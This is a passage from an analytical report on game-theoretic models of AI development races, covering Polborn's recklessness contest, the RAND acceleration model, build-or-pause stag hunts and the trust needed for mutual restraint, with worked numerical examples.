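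They add that racing weakens even the technical safety work. A test that reveals a dangerous system is of little use if the developer is under too much pressure to stop. And if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more powerful one replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced systems to study and to use as assistants. The model of Stafford and colleagues cannot settle this disagreement, because knowledge in the model grows at the same rate whatever the states do.

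Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarize their argument in four payoff tables. Only the order of the numbers matters.

| View of the race | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| With the risks of racing added | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| With a less decisive victory | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| With the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

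The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas, and the last is a stag hunt. But the tables understate Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case, because the value of holding back alone stays at 0 throughout. A less decisive victory should affect this value most, since, as they note, losing would be much less frightening if the winner could not dominate everyone else. If the value rose above 1, holding back would be the best reply even to a rival that raced, and in the last row neither side would need to trust the other. They also set aside the possibility that human extinction is much worse than a rival's dominance, which could lower the value of mutual racing below 0 and have the same effect.

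They are less sure what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, but they answer that no rival is certain to, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still see no sign that China is bent on racing to superintelligence, and warn that an American race might provoke China into racing.

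### Whose fear of losing matters

Aschenbrenner writes about what America would lose, but he also says that America is ahead, and in the model the most dangerous gamble comes from the state that is behind. If superintelligence would let the winner disarm a nuclear power, China has as much reason to fear an American victory as America has to fear a Chinese one. So the more convincing his account of defeat, the more likely a capable China would be to gamble. He anticipates something like this when he warns of last-ditch attempts at sabotage.

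A larger American lead helps in the model only if it leaves China with almost no chance. Aschenbrenner himself thinks China could build enough chips and power plants, and steal enough algorithms, to stay in contention. That matches the case of a capable laggard in the worked example, where the risk was 41 percent.

His proposed deal would help more. He wants America, once it is clearly going to win, to promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. This would make defeat less bad for China and so lower its enmity, but the offer may come too late, since a laggard that expects to lose has reason to gamble before then. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a similar bargain, in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries. They find that when the rewards of supremacy are high, such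 a pact prevents a race only if the gap between the rivals is moderate. An earlier offer, made while the outcome is still open, looks more promising.

Even a terrible defeat does not by itself imply high enmity, because enmity also depends on how much worse a catastrophe would be. In the worked example, the laggard gambles only if the fall from victory to defeat is at least 3.8 times as large as the further fall from defeat to disaster. A ratio that high is hard to believe if the disaster is extinction, which Compton at first would not risk at all, even to avoid Nazi rule. It is easier to believe if the disaster is a war or an accident that the country would survive. The required ratio is lower if the gamble is less dangerous. For example, it would be only 1 if the laggard were certain to lose without gambling and the gamble were as likely to bring victory as disaster.

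Public statements give only a rough idea of how governments make this comparison. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which concerns the gap between victory and defeat. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could threaten human survival, which concerns the gap between defeat and catastrophe. Days later, Trump said that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. A government could consistently believe both that winning matters enormously and that extinction would be far worse than losing. In this model, such a government would wait if it were behind.

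## Polborn's 2025 contest: recklessness despite a small prize

Polborn assumes that every contestant ends up with a working version of the technology, and that the version built most recklessly determines whether they all survive. In the 2013 race, by contrast, a losing team endangered nobody, however reckless it had been. Polborn finds that contestants may take enormous risks for a prize they value far less than survival if a small advantage in strength is usually enough to win it.

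### The contest

Each of N players chooses a level of recklessness, x, between 0 and a maximum, x̄. For a bomb, x could be the explosive yield; for an AI system, it could be how much the developer lets the system do on its own. Catastrophe strikes if the highest x anyone chooses reaches a threshold that nobody knows in advance. To show how badly experts can misjudge such things, Polborn cites a hydrogen bomb test that yielded two and a half times as much as its designers had calculated, because they thought one ingredient of the fuel was nearly inert.

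If there is no catastrophe, the players compete under a rule that economists call a Tullock contest. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) traces it to papers that Gordon Tullock published in 1967 and 1974. Player i wins with probability

xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + x₂^α + … + x_N^α).

The exponent α measures how decisive the contest is. A player with 10 percent more x than its only rival wins 57 percent of the time when α is 3 and 95 percent when α is 30.

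Polborn assigns a payoff of −1 to catastrophe, 0 to losing safely and π to winning. This π is the stakes ratio, and it can differ between players. If losing leaves a player where it started, a π of 0.1 means the shared loss is ten times the prize, and a π of 0.01 means it is a hundred times the prize. The only disadvantage of holding back is being weaker in the contest. A lone player would win at any x above zero, so it would take no risk.

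### Why everyone takes the same risk

Whenever two players choose different levels of x, the more careful one can improve its chance of winning by raising its x to just below its rival's. This adds no danger, because the danger depends only on the highest x. Polborn therefore concludes that all players choose the same x in any equilibrium where nobody randomizes, even if they value the prize very differently.

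For the same reason, maximum recklessness is always an equilibrium. If a rival has chosen x̄, a player that holds back lowers its own chance of winning without reducing the probability of catastrophe. It therefore has no reason to hold back, however large the shared loss is relative to the prize.

This result is less robust than it looks, because it holds only if the more careful player's level of recklessness has no effect on the risk. Gan assumes that a catastrophe can start at any company's frontier, so one company's restraint lowers the risk even while its rivals keep racing. Giving the more careful player even a small influence on the risk can remove the reckless equilibrium from Polborn's model. Suppose there are two players with a π of 0.1, full recklessness carries a 50 percent risk, and the risk depends on a weighted average of the two levels. If the lower level has more than 5 percent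 of the weight, a player facing a fully reckless rival does better to give up the contest altogether, whether α is 3 or 30. If π is 0.01, a weight of just over 0.5 percent is enough. A worse disaster therefore undermines the reckless equilibrium unless the most reckless player alone determines the risk.

### How careful an equilibrium can be

Levels below x̄ may also be equilibria. Nobody wants to go lower than the others, so a shared level is an equilibrium if nobody would gain by going higher. Going higher adds the same risk whoever does it, but the better chance of winning is worth most to the player with the largest π. If that player would not go higher, nobody would. The largest π therefore determines how careful an equilibrium can be.

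To find the limit, take two players with the same π who have both chosen x, and let q be the risk of catastrophe at that level. Polborn uses a quantity called the survival elasticity, ε, which is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when x rises by 1 percent. If raising x from 100 to 101 lowers the chance of survival from 0.6 to 0.588, the elasticity is 2. When one player raises its x by 1 percent, two things change:

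- Its chance of winning, if there is no catastrophe, rises by about α/4 percentage points. The expected gain is (1 − q)πα/4 hundredths of a unit.
- The chance of survival falls by (1 − q)ε hundredths. Survival is worth 1 + π/2 to the player, because it avoids the catastrophe and keeps an even chance of the prize. The expected loss is (1 − q)ε(1 + π/2) hundredths.

The player stays where it is if the loss is at least as large as the gain, which requires

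ε ≥ απ/(4 + 2π).

Now suppose that the risk is proportional to x. A 1 percent increase in x then raises q by 1 percent of its value, and the chance of survival falls by q/(1 − q) percent. The survival elasticity is therefore equal to the odds of catastrophe. Setting the two sides of the condition equal gives the risk in the safest equilibrium:

q = απ/(απ + 4 + 2π).

When π is 0.1 and α is 3, the risk is 0.3/4.5, or 6.7 percent. The next table gives the risk for other values. It also gives the shared loss, assuming that a player who loses the contest ends up where it started.

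| π | Shared loss | Risk when α is 3 | Risk when α is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 times the prize | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 0.01 | 100 times the prize | 0.7% | 6.9% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 times the prize | 0.07% | 0.7% |

Players keep raising x until the next increase would add enough risk to deter them. At a very low x, a 1 percent increase adds almost no risk, but it improves the chance of winning as much as it would at a high x.

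When α is 3, a loss ten times as large cuts the risk to about a tenth, but making the contest ten times as decisive almost cancels that reduction. For any fixed α, the risk in the safest equilibrium falls toward zero as the loss grows without limit. The contest also matters in Gan's calibrated model of AI companies, where racing is riskier than a common limit on speed partly because companies compete for the prize and partly because each neglects the hazard it imposes on others. The contest accounts for 65 percent of the extra risk if development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and for 44 percent if that chance is 25 percent.

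One cautious player does not make the race safer. If both players have a π of 0.001 and α is 3, the risk can be as low as 0.07 percent. If one of them instead has a π of 0.1, the risk is at least 6.7 percent in every equilibrium. The cautious player considers the disaster a thousand times as bad as the prize is good, but it still matches its rival because holding back alone would not reduce the danger.

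The formula for q doesn't depend on how dangerous the technology is at a given x. If safety research halved the risk at every x, the players in the safest equilibrium would double x and face the same 6.7 percent. Stafford and colleagues found something similar when a safer technology gave states a reason to deploy it early. In Polborn's model, safety research starts to help once players have reached x̄ and can't loosen their restrictions further.

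Even in the safest equilibrium, each player can be worse off than if they lost for certain but survived, which is worth 0. An even chance of a prize worth 0.1 justifies a risk of at most 4.8 percent, so at a risk of 6.7 percent each player's expected payoff is −0.02. In this example, the expected payoff is negative whenever α is greater than 2 + π.

### When only full recklessness is left

The safest equilibrium in the formula exists only if its risk is below the highest risk the players can create. With a π of 0.1 and an α of 3, players would stop at a risk of 6.7 percent. If full recklessness carries a risk of just 5 percent, they never reach that point, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose x̄.

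The condition can be turned around to show how large the shared loss must be before any restraint is possible. Let q̄ be the risk at full recklessness, and suppose again that losing leaves a player where it started. Then D/W must exceed

α(1 − q̄)/(4q̄) − 1/2.

| Risk at full recklessness | Loss needed when α is 3 | Loss needed when α is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 times the prize | 7 times the prize |
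| 10% | 6.25 times the prize | 67 times the prize |
| 5% | 13.75 times the prize | 142 times the prize |
| 1% | 73.75 times the prize | 742 times the prize |

When the technology is less dangerous, it takes a worse disaster to make players hold back, because the last steps toward full recklessness add so little risk. Players may still take far more risk than the prize justifies. With a loss 100 times the prize, an α of 30 and a maximum risk of 5 percent, each player takes the full 5 percent risk, while an even chance of the prize would justify a risk of about 0.5 percent.

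However small π is, full recklessness is the only equilibrium when α is high enough. This is Polborn's main result, and it depends on the risk rising gradually with x. If everyone knew exactly where the threshold lay, they could all stop just short of it, and no advantage in the contest would tempt anyone into certain disaster. A city government that announced how much violence would bring a crackdown might hold rival gangs just below that level, whereas a vague threat lets each gang gamble on a little more. Nobody can announce such a threshold for the atmosphere or an untested AI system.

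### Whether players would find the safest equilibrium

When the model has several equilibria, the players could settle on any of them. Polborn thinks the safest is a natural one to expect, an argument he takes from the economist Jack Hirshleifer. In Hirshleifer's best-known example, retold in Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, the people of a low-lying island each build a stretch of dyke. The sea floods them all if it gets over the lowest stretch, so nobody gains by building higher than the lowest stretch elsewhere. Any shared height up to some limit is an equilibrium. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985) puts the outcome at the upper end of this range. Brooks quotes a later textbook's argument that if the islanders' choices are going to match anyway, they will plausibly match at the best level, but replies that nothing guarantees it.

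The argument is stronger if people move in turn, because only the best equilibrium then survives, as Varian shows in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. The first person knows that the second will match any effort up to the level the second prefers, so the first has no reason to start lower. Polborn says the same holds in his contest.

But islanders have no prize to fight over, and in Polborn's contest a first player that is too careful gives its rival a reason to take more risk. The safest equilibrium is the lowest x that the rival will match rather than exceed. At a π of 0.1 and an α of 3, this equilibrium gives the first player an expected payoff of −0.02, so it does better by choosing an x of zero. Its rival can then win with the slightest positive x and has no reason to take more than a negligible risk. The first player loses but survives, for a payoff close to 0. Moving in turn can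 therefore make the contest even safer than Polborn suggests. The order matters because the danger is shared. *Optimal Sequential Contests* notes that in an ordinary Tullock contest between two players, the outcome is the same whether they move together or in turn.

For this to work, the first player must be unable to change its mind, and the second must see what the first has done. Both conditions are hard to meet. A company that restricts its AI today can loosen the restrictions tomorrow. The second condition can also fail. Polborn quotes Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, who recalled that fear of an uncontrolled chain reaction contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue a bomb, yet the Americans kept racing because they feared a German one.

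If the players choose at the same time, theory alone doesn't determine which equilibrium they will reach, but experiments offer some guidance. Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, review experiments in which each player picks a number from 1 to 7, and all do best if everyone picks 7. In groups of 14 to 16, choices quickly sank toward 1, but pairs who stayed together coordinated on 7. In another game, two-way communication eliminated coordination failures. Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in and outside the laboratory. This is encouraging for a race between two powers that talk to each other. However, players in these experiments picked low numbers only to protect themselves, since they couldn't win anything from the others that way.

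How much players lose by guessing wrong also affects their choices. Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, had randomly matched pairs choose effort levels between 110 and 170 for ten rounds. Each player earned the lower of the two efforts, minus a charge of either a quarter or three quarters of their own effort. At both charges, any effort level was an equilibrium if both players chose it. Average efforts started near the middle of the range at both charges, but by the fifth round they were clearly lower under the higher charge.

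Goeree and Holt connect this to risk dominance. Of two equilibria, the risk-dominant one is the one where a player would lose more by leaving it while the rival stays. In Polborn's contest with a π of 0.1, an α of 3 and a 50 percent risk at full recklessness, a player loses 0.43 by jumping from the safest equilibrium to full recklessness, but only 0.025 by making the opposite move. If these were the only two options, a player should choose the safer one as long as it believed its rival had at least a 5.5 percent chance of doing the same. At an α of 30, that chance would need to be at least 28 percent.

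Small steps toward recklessness are harder to resist. At the safest equilibrium, the gain from going slightly higher exactly offsets the added risk, so a small increase barely changes a player's payoff, while falling slightly behind a rival lowers it. A slightly more reckless equilibrium therefore risk-dominates the safest one, and the same comparison favors further small steps until the odds of catastrophe have doubled. With an α of 3, this raises the risk from 6.7 to 12.5 percent. With an α of 30, it would raise the risk from 42 to 59 percent, which is beyond the maximum in this example, so the players would move step by step to full recklessness. Hirshleifer's argument is therefore most persuasive when the contest is not very decisive, and even then the players may end up somewhat above the safest level.

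### More than two contestants

Polborn finds that the danger is greatest with two players, as long as no π is above 1. With more players, a small increase in x is less likely to decide who wins. But a player still loses about as much by causing a catastrophe because, in his words, "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die". With a π of 0.1 and an α of 3, the risk in the safest equilibrium falls from 6.7 percent with two players to 4.7 percent with five.

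The improvement is smaller in a very decisive contest. At an α of 30, Polborn's formula gives a risk of 32 percent for five players, compared with 41.7 percent for two. But the formula accounts only for tiny increases in x. At a risk of 32 percent, a player would gain by raising its x by about 6 percent, which is enough to get well ahead of all four rivals at once. The lowest risk that also deters these larger increases is about 38 percent.

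In Gan's model, by contrast, each company races harder when there are more companies. He holds the industry's total hazard fixed at any given speed, so each extra company reduces the share of the hazard that any one company controls. In Polborn's model, the company that goes highest sets the whole risk, regardless of how many others there are. In a later paper, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, including Polborn, find that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments.

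Extra players may also be keener than those already in the contest. Varian notes that when a system is only as reliable as its weakest part and people differ, a larger group is likely to include somebody worse. For example, if α is 3 and a third player with a π of 0.5 joins two players who each have a π of 0.1, the risk in the safest equilibrium rises from 6.7 to 22 percent.

### When recklessness is expensive

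So far, the only drawback of raising x has been the added risk. Polborn also considers players who must pay to raise it, for example by investing more in the technology. Players who value the prize about equally still choose the same x, but one who values it much less may now choose a lower x. He adds that if raising x is expensive enough, a very decisive contest no longer makes everyone fully reckless.

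The cost can also remove the reckless equilibrium that always existed before. In the earlier example with two players, a π of 0.1, an α of 3 and a 50 percent risk at full recklessness, each player has a one in four chance of surviving and winning if both go to x̄. Once going to x̄ costs more than a quarter of the prize, a player does better by dropping out, even though its rival still poses a danger.

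Decisive contests leave contestants with little surplus even when their effort creates no shared danger. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives the surplus in an ordinary Tullock contest of this kind. After subtracting the cost of effort, two players each keep a fraction 1/2 − α/4 of the prize, where α measures how decisive the contest is. This fraction falls to zero when α reaches 2 and stays there at higher values.

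A small prize therefore limits recklessness if recklessness is expensive. No player will spend more than the prize is worth, so if reaching x̄ costs more than that, no player will reach it, however decisive the contest is. Removing restrictions from a finished AI system costs its developer very little, which fits Polborn's main model. Building a more powerful system requires chips, data centers and electricity, and a developer will pay for them only if the prize is large enough.

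## Two-choice games: when a larger loss makes restraint stable

In Polborn's contest, players can always take slightly more risk, and if the contest is very decisive, they keep doing so however small the prize. Many models of AI races instead give each side only two choices, such as racing or pausing. In these models, a player that abandons restraint takes on all the extra danger at once, so a large enough shared loss will deter it as long as its rival holds back too.

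The prospect of loss often doesn't deter a company whose rival is already racing, because the danger exists anyway. The game is then a stag hunt, with a safe equilibrium and a reckless one. Public discussion more often assumes a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), for example, describes developers who agree that AI may soon have to slow down but think no company can do so alone. Like the statements by Hassabis and Amodei, that could be true in either game. The games differ in whether a company would still race if it were sure that the others had stopped.

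### The RAND model

In a RAND report, Abraham and colleagues model two countries that each choose between a baseline path to AGI and an accelerated path with less emphasis on reducing risk. The first country to reach AGI receives a payoff, A, and the other receives a smaller payoff, B, from adopting the technology later. If both take the same path, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country gets there first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both suffer a shared loss, c.

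Suppose the rival stays on the baseline path. By accelerating, a country raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and being first instead of second is worth A − B. It therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and pays c. Holding back is the better reply if

c > (0.5 − x)(A − B).

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the threshold is 0.2 × 80, or 16. The next table gives a country's expected payoffs for one loss below the threshold and one above it.

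| Country | Rival | Country's payoff when c is 10 | Country's payoff when c is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 66 | 46 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 34 | 14 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50 | 30 |

When c is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, although both would get 60 if they both held back and only 50 if they both accelerated. When c is 30, a country that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium.

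Mutual acceleration also remains an equilibrium, however large c is, because one accelerating country is enough to cause the whole loss. If the other returns to the baseline path, it still bears all of c, and its payoff falls by 16 because its chance of being first drops from 50 to 30 percent.

The parameter c is best read as an expected loss, not as the size of a catastrophe. If acceleration adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, c reaches 16 only if the catastrophe causes each country a loss of 800, which is eight times the first country's payoff. If acceleration adds 10 points, a loss of 160 is enough. Countries can also lower the threshold without changing the danger. It falls from 16 to 8 if the second country receives 60 instead of 20, or if accelerating alone gives a 60 percent chance of being first instead of 70 percent.

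### When countries choose again and again

In a second version of the model, countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. In each round that ends without it, they collect an interim return from the AI they already have. Suppose first that each country picks one path and keeps to it, and let a be the chance that AGI arrives in any given round. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if

[(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] × a/(1 − a) < C − F,

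where C is a country's interim return when both hold back and F is its return when it accelerates alone. With c at 10, the term in square brackets is 6. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, restraint has to earn at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn 6 more. If the two returns are equal, c still has to exceed 16.

Restraint is easier to sustain if countries respond to what the other has done. Abraham and colleagues examine a "grim trigger" strategy, in which both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. When interim returns are the same on every path, their condition for restraint simplifies to

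c > a(0.5 − x)(A − B).

With a 10 percent chance of AGI in each round, c now only has to exceed 1.6. A country that breaks the agreement has a better chance of being first for only one round, until its rival notices, but it will suffer the shared loss whenever AGI arrives. The rival's threat to accelerate in return is credible because mutual acceleration is an equilibrium.

This calculation assumes that the rival notices cheating within one round. Abraham and colleagues stress that punishment works only if countries can detect cheating. Racing may also bring higher returns before the technology arrives, for instance if faster developers have better products to sell. Suppose a country that accelerates earns 2 more per round than it would under mutual restraint, whether or not its rival accelerates too. If the technology has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, countries expect about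 nine rounds of such returns, and the loss needed for restraint rises from 1.6 to 19.6, which is more than in the one-shot game.

Repeating the game does not help in every model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), also published by RAND, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Root finds that repeated play makes the competition worse, as do new superweapons and the option of striking first. But a shared danger could again create conditions for cooperation, here as existential and systemic risks accumulate.

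### Build or pause

Somebody always builds AGI in the model by Abraham and colleagues, even if both countries are careful. Other models let both sides decide not to build at all. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) compares three such games. The first is an ordinary arms race in which each side can spend 1 unit to build weapons. A side that builds alone takes the other's 10 units, so both build. In the second, everyone loses everything if anyone builds, so neither side has a reason to build even if the other does.

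The third game is halfway between them, with a 50 percent chance of doom if anyone builds. A side that builds alone loses 1 by building and is then as likely to lose 10 as to gain 10, for an expected payoff of −1. If neither side builds, each gets 0, so it is better not to build if the other side won't. But if both build, each can expect −6, while a side that holds back alone can expect −10. Each side does best to copy the other, which makes this a stag hunt.

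With the same payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of doom is below 45 percent and a stag hunt between 45 and 90 percent. Above 90 percent, holding back is best whatever the other side does, because the small chance of a useful victory no longer covers the cost of building. Grace admits that the numbers are made up. The results depend heavily on the assumption that doom and defeat by the rival are equally bad, each a loss of 10. For anyone who thinks extinction is much worse than defeat, the stag hunt begins at a much lower chance of doom.

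*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, which a philosophy teacher posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, lets the size of the catastrophe vary. If neither side builds an AI, both get 0. If one side builds, it loses control of its AI with probability q, and both sides lose D. Otherwise the builder gains W and its rival loses an amount here called L. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first AI matters, because it can defeat or prevent any later one.

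A player whose rival has paused is in the lone actor's position, so pausing is the better reply if the chance of doom exceeds the break-even risk:

q > W/(W + D).

The post's author considers it conservative to suppose that doom is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, which would make restraint stable at any risk above 10 percent. The author also finds it plausible that doom is at least 99 times as bad, which would make restraint stable at any risk above 1 percent.

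One reader questioned these ratios in a comment, arguing that for a leader who expects superintelligence to cure aging, building it quickly could mean living almost forever instead of dying. If that made the prize as large as the loss, the threshold would be 50 percent. The author replied that heads of AI companies might think this way but that government leaders probably don't.

The threshold does not depend on L, the cost of losing. A player cannot lose to a rival that has paused, so even a very large L gives the player no reason to break a pause that the rival is certain to keep. By contrast, the threshold in the RAND model depends on A − B, the gap between coming first and coming second. One country comes second even if both are careful, and each can reduce its chance of coming second by accelerating. Fear of defeat can therefore undermine an agreement to slow down even when both sides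 fully trust each other, but it can undermine an agreement to stop only if one side doubts the other.

### Ash's objection

The post replies to Hunter Ash, who argued on social media earlier in 2026 that nobody can stop the AI race. Ash rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons that supporters of a pause often make. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and fear of retaliation keeps its rival from attacking. But if AI is as dangerous as its critics believe, Ash argues, building it and using it are the same act. A country that has paused has nothing to retaliate with, and it loses if its rival secretly builds an AI that works. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

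The LessWrong author answers that a pause does not depend on retaliation. The danger of its own AI deters a builder even if no rival ever responds. The chance of doom has to exceed 50 percent to deter building only if doom is no worse than winning is good. If the loss is nine times the prize, a player facing a 20 percent risk would turn down the chance to build alone, because it would expect to gain 0.8 times the prize and lose 1.8 times the prize.

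This answers the claim about 50 percent, but some of Ash's worry remains. Retaliation depends on what a country's rival can do, whereas a builder's fear of its own AI depends on what the builder believes. Suppose the loss is nine times the prize, and one side puts the risk at 20 percent while the other puts it at 5 percent. The second side will build even if it is certain that the first won't. The first, if it knows this, has no reason to pause. So restraint requires every contestant to put the risk above the threshold and to know that the others do too. The post cites AI executives who have put the risk at 10 percent or more, but the race resumes if even one powerful builder's estimate is below the threshold.

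Ash is also right that a paused country would be helpless against a rival that cheated and succeeded. That possibility affects how confident a country should be before it pauses, but not whether restraint is an equilibrium.

### How much trust restraint requires

The post does not calculate the necessary confidence, so the arithmetic below is this report's own, using only the post's payoffs. The example has a prize of 1, a shared loss of 9, a 20 percent risk of doom and a penalty of 1 for losing. These are the stakes of the first stag hunt described earlier, divided by ten.

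- If the rival pauses, building is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9, or −1, and pausing is worth 0. Pausing is better by 1.
- If the rival builds, the risk of doom is 20 percent either way. Building gives the player an even chance of winning instead of certain defeat, which is worth 0.8 × (1 + 1)/2, or 0.8. Pausing is worse by 0.8.

If p is the probability that the rival will pause, then pausing is at least as good as racing when p × 1 is at least (1 − p) × 0.8, which requires p to be at least 0.8/1.8, or 44 percent. If the payoff from losing is −5 instead of −1, pausing alone is worse than racing by 0.8 × (1 + 5)/2, or 2.4, and the required probability rises to 2.4/3.4, or 71 percent.

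The same comparison determines which equilibrium is risk-dominant, in the sense used for Polborn's contest. When the harm from losing is 1, mutual pausing is risk-dominant because the required probability is below 50 percent. Mutual building becomes risk-dominant once the harm exceeds 1.5, so it is risk-dominant when the harm is 5. A player that has no idea what its rival will do should therefore pause when the harm is 1 and build when it is 5, although the break-even risk is 10 percent in both cases.

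The next table shows how the required trust changes with the size of the shared loss. The prize is still 1 and the risk of doom is still 20 percent.

| Shared loss D | Trust required if losing costs nothing | If losing costs 1 | If losing costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 67% | 80% | 92% |
| 9 | 29% | 44% | 71% |
| 19 | 12% | 21% | 44% |
| 99 | 2% | 4% | 11% |

At a loss of 4, the risk of 20 percent equals the break-even risk, so restraint is only just possible, and a player with the slightest doubt about its rival will build. Such a player would be as nervous as one in a prisoner's dilemma. As the loss grows, the trust required for restraint falls toward zero, although mutual building always remains an equilibrium. A player facing a loss 99 times the prize should pause even if it thinks its rival will probably build, provided it sees a reasonable chance that the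 rival will pause.

The RAND model has an even simpler rule. Accelerating gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B) whatever its rival does, but adds a loss of c only if the rival holds back. Restraint is therefore the better choice when the country's confidence that its rival will hold back exceeds the threshold, (0.5 − x)(A − B), divided by c. In the example with a threshold of 16, the required confidence is 53 percent when c is 30 and 10 percent when c is 160.

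Low trust can produce a race even between states that see no benefit in winning beyond their own safety. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a United States that is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, leaving America either dominated or facing an AI that nobody controls. It regards domination and loss of control as equally bad, so it builds. It would rather that nobody built, but will stop only if it is more than 90 percent sure that China will too.

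Katzke and Futerman nevertheless expect restraint to be achievable, because they think this calculation leaves out most of the danger. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power. If so, a rival has reason to attack the project before it is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons that it hopes won't start a nuclear war. Whoever controls a successful project could also overpower everyone else in their own country, which would end the democracy that the race was meant to protect. If these dangers raised the total risk of building from 10 to 40 percent, America would need to be only 60 percent sure that China would hold back before doing the same.

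They call the situation a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt, and distinguish two ways out of it. The first is commitment, which changes the payoffs, for example by making a government that breaks its word look dishonest. They doubt that such a penalty would matter much to a state that believes its survival is at stake. The second is verification, which gives each side confidence that the other is holding back, without changing the payoffs. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, reaches a similar view about companies after reading Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, in which a coordinated slowdown depends on both trust and transparency.

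Katzke and Futerman cite work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance often see enough to threaten the inspected country's security. The problem is worst for technologies that a country uses everywhere and whose military and civilian versions look alike. Katzke and Futerman concede that this describes AI in general, but they expect a superintelligence project to stand out and to be separate from the rest of the economy. This is the least convincing part of their argument, because the companies that hope to build superintelligence are doing so by improving the same general-purpose models that they sell to the public, in the same kinds of data centers.

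### What would remove the reckless equilibrium

As in Polborn's contest, the reckless equilibrium persists when the loss is larger only because a player that holds back alone does not reduce the danger. Several changes to the two-choice games would let that player reduce it somewhat.

Abraham and colleagues mention, as a limitation of their model, that two accelerating countries might create more risk than one. Suppose the second country to accelerate adds as much to the expected loss as the first. A country then gains 16 and loses c by accelerating, whatever its rival does. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 16, and if c is above 16 both countries hold back without needing to trust each other, so no value of c produces a stag hunt.

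The LessWrong author makes the same point in a comment about the build-or-pause game. If the first AI doesn't stop the second, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of causing doom, the risk when both sides build is 36 percent. With a prize of 1, a shared loss of 9 and a penalty of 1 for losing, a player whose rival builds expects −3.24 from building and −2.6 from pausing, so mutual building is no longer an equilibrium. If the penalty for losing is 5, building remains the better reply (−4.52 against −5.8) until the shared loss exceeds 17. The penalty for losing therefore affects whether mutual building is stable, even though it had no effect on the threshold for a stable pause.

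In a 2023 essay for Time, Grace raised the question of added danger by comparing AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person considers sprinting because Bob might sprint anyway and would be less careful. If Bob's sprint is certain to strain the ice as much as any number of people could, a second sprinter has little to lose, but if each runner adds to the strain, the second may be the one who breaks it.

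In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (April 2026), Grace offers another comparison, in which cities hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The comparison is meant to separate the claim that developers are moving fast from the claim that moving fast is in their interest, since people often confuse the two. Developers' obvious haste proves only the first claim, yet people use the second to justify putting others at risk, and to dismiss coordination as hopeless because rivals supposedly have every incentive to race.

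The distinction is sound, since players in a stag hunt may race only because they expect each other to. But a rival's haste is still evidence about what it will do next, and in a stag hunt that can be a good reason to race. The wooden horses avoid this difficulty because each one mainly endangers the city that lets it in, so a city that leaves its own horse outside is safer whatever its neighbors do. If soldiers from a single horse could destroy every city, refusing one would protect a city much less.

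A contestant that holds back might also make its rival safer. Grace's more detailed 2022 model has two developers divide their effort between safety and speed, with half of each one's safety work also benefiting the other. In one example, unsafe AGI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and another 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. One developer puts everything into speed and is somewhat more likely than the other to misuse a victory. The other would have an even chance of winning if it also put everything into speed, and no chance if it put everything into safety. Grace finds that it should still choose safety, because making its rival half safe is worth more than an even chance of winning unsafely.

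That result depends on the rival using the safety research, as the skeptic points out in an imagined conversation in the same essay. In the build-or-pause game with a 20 percent risk, suppose that a player that pauses can halve its rival's risk by sharing what it learns, and that the rival uses it. If losing the race is as bad as winning is good, pausing is the best reply to a rival that builds if the shared loss is more than 9 times the prize. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, the shared loss has to be more than 29 times the prize.

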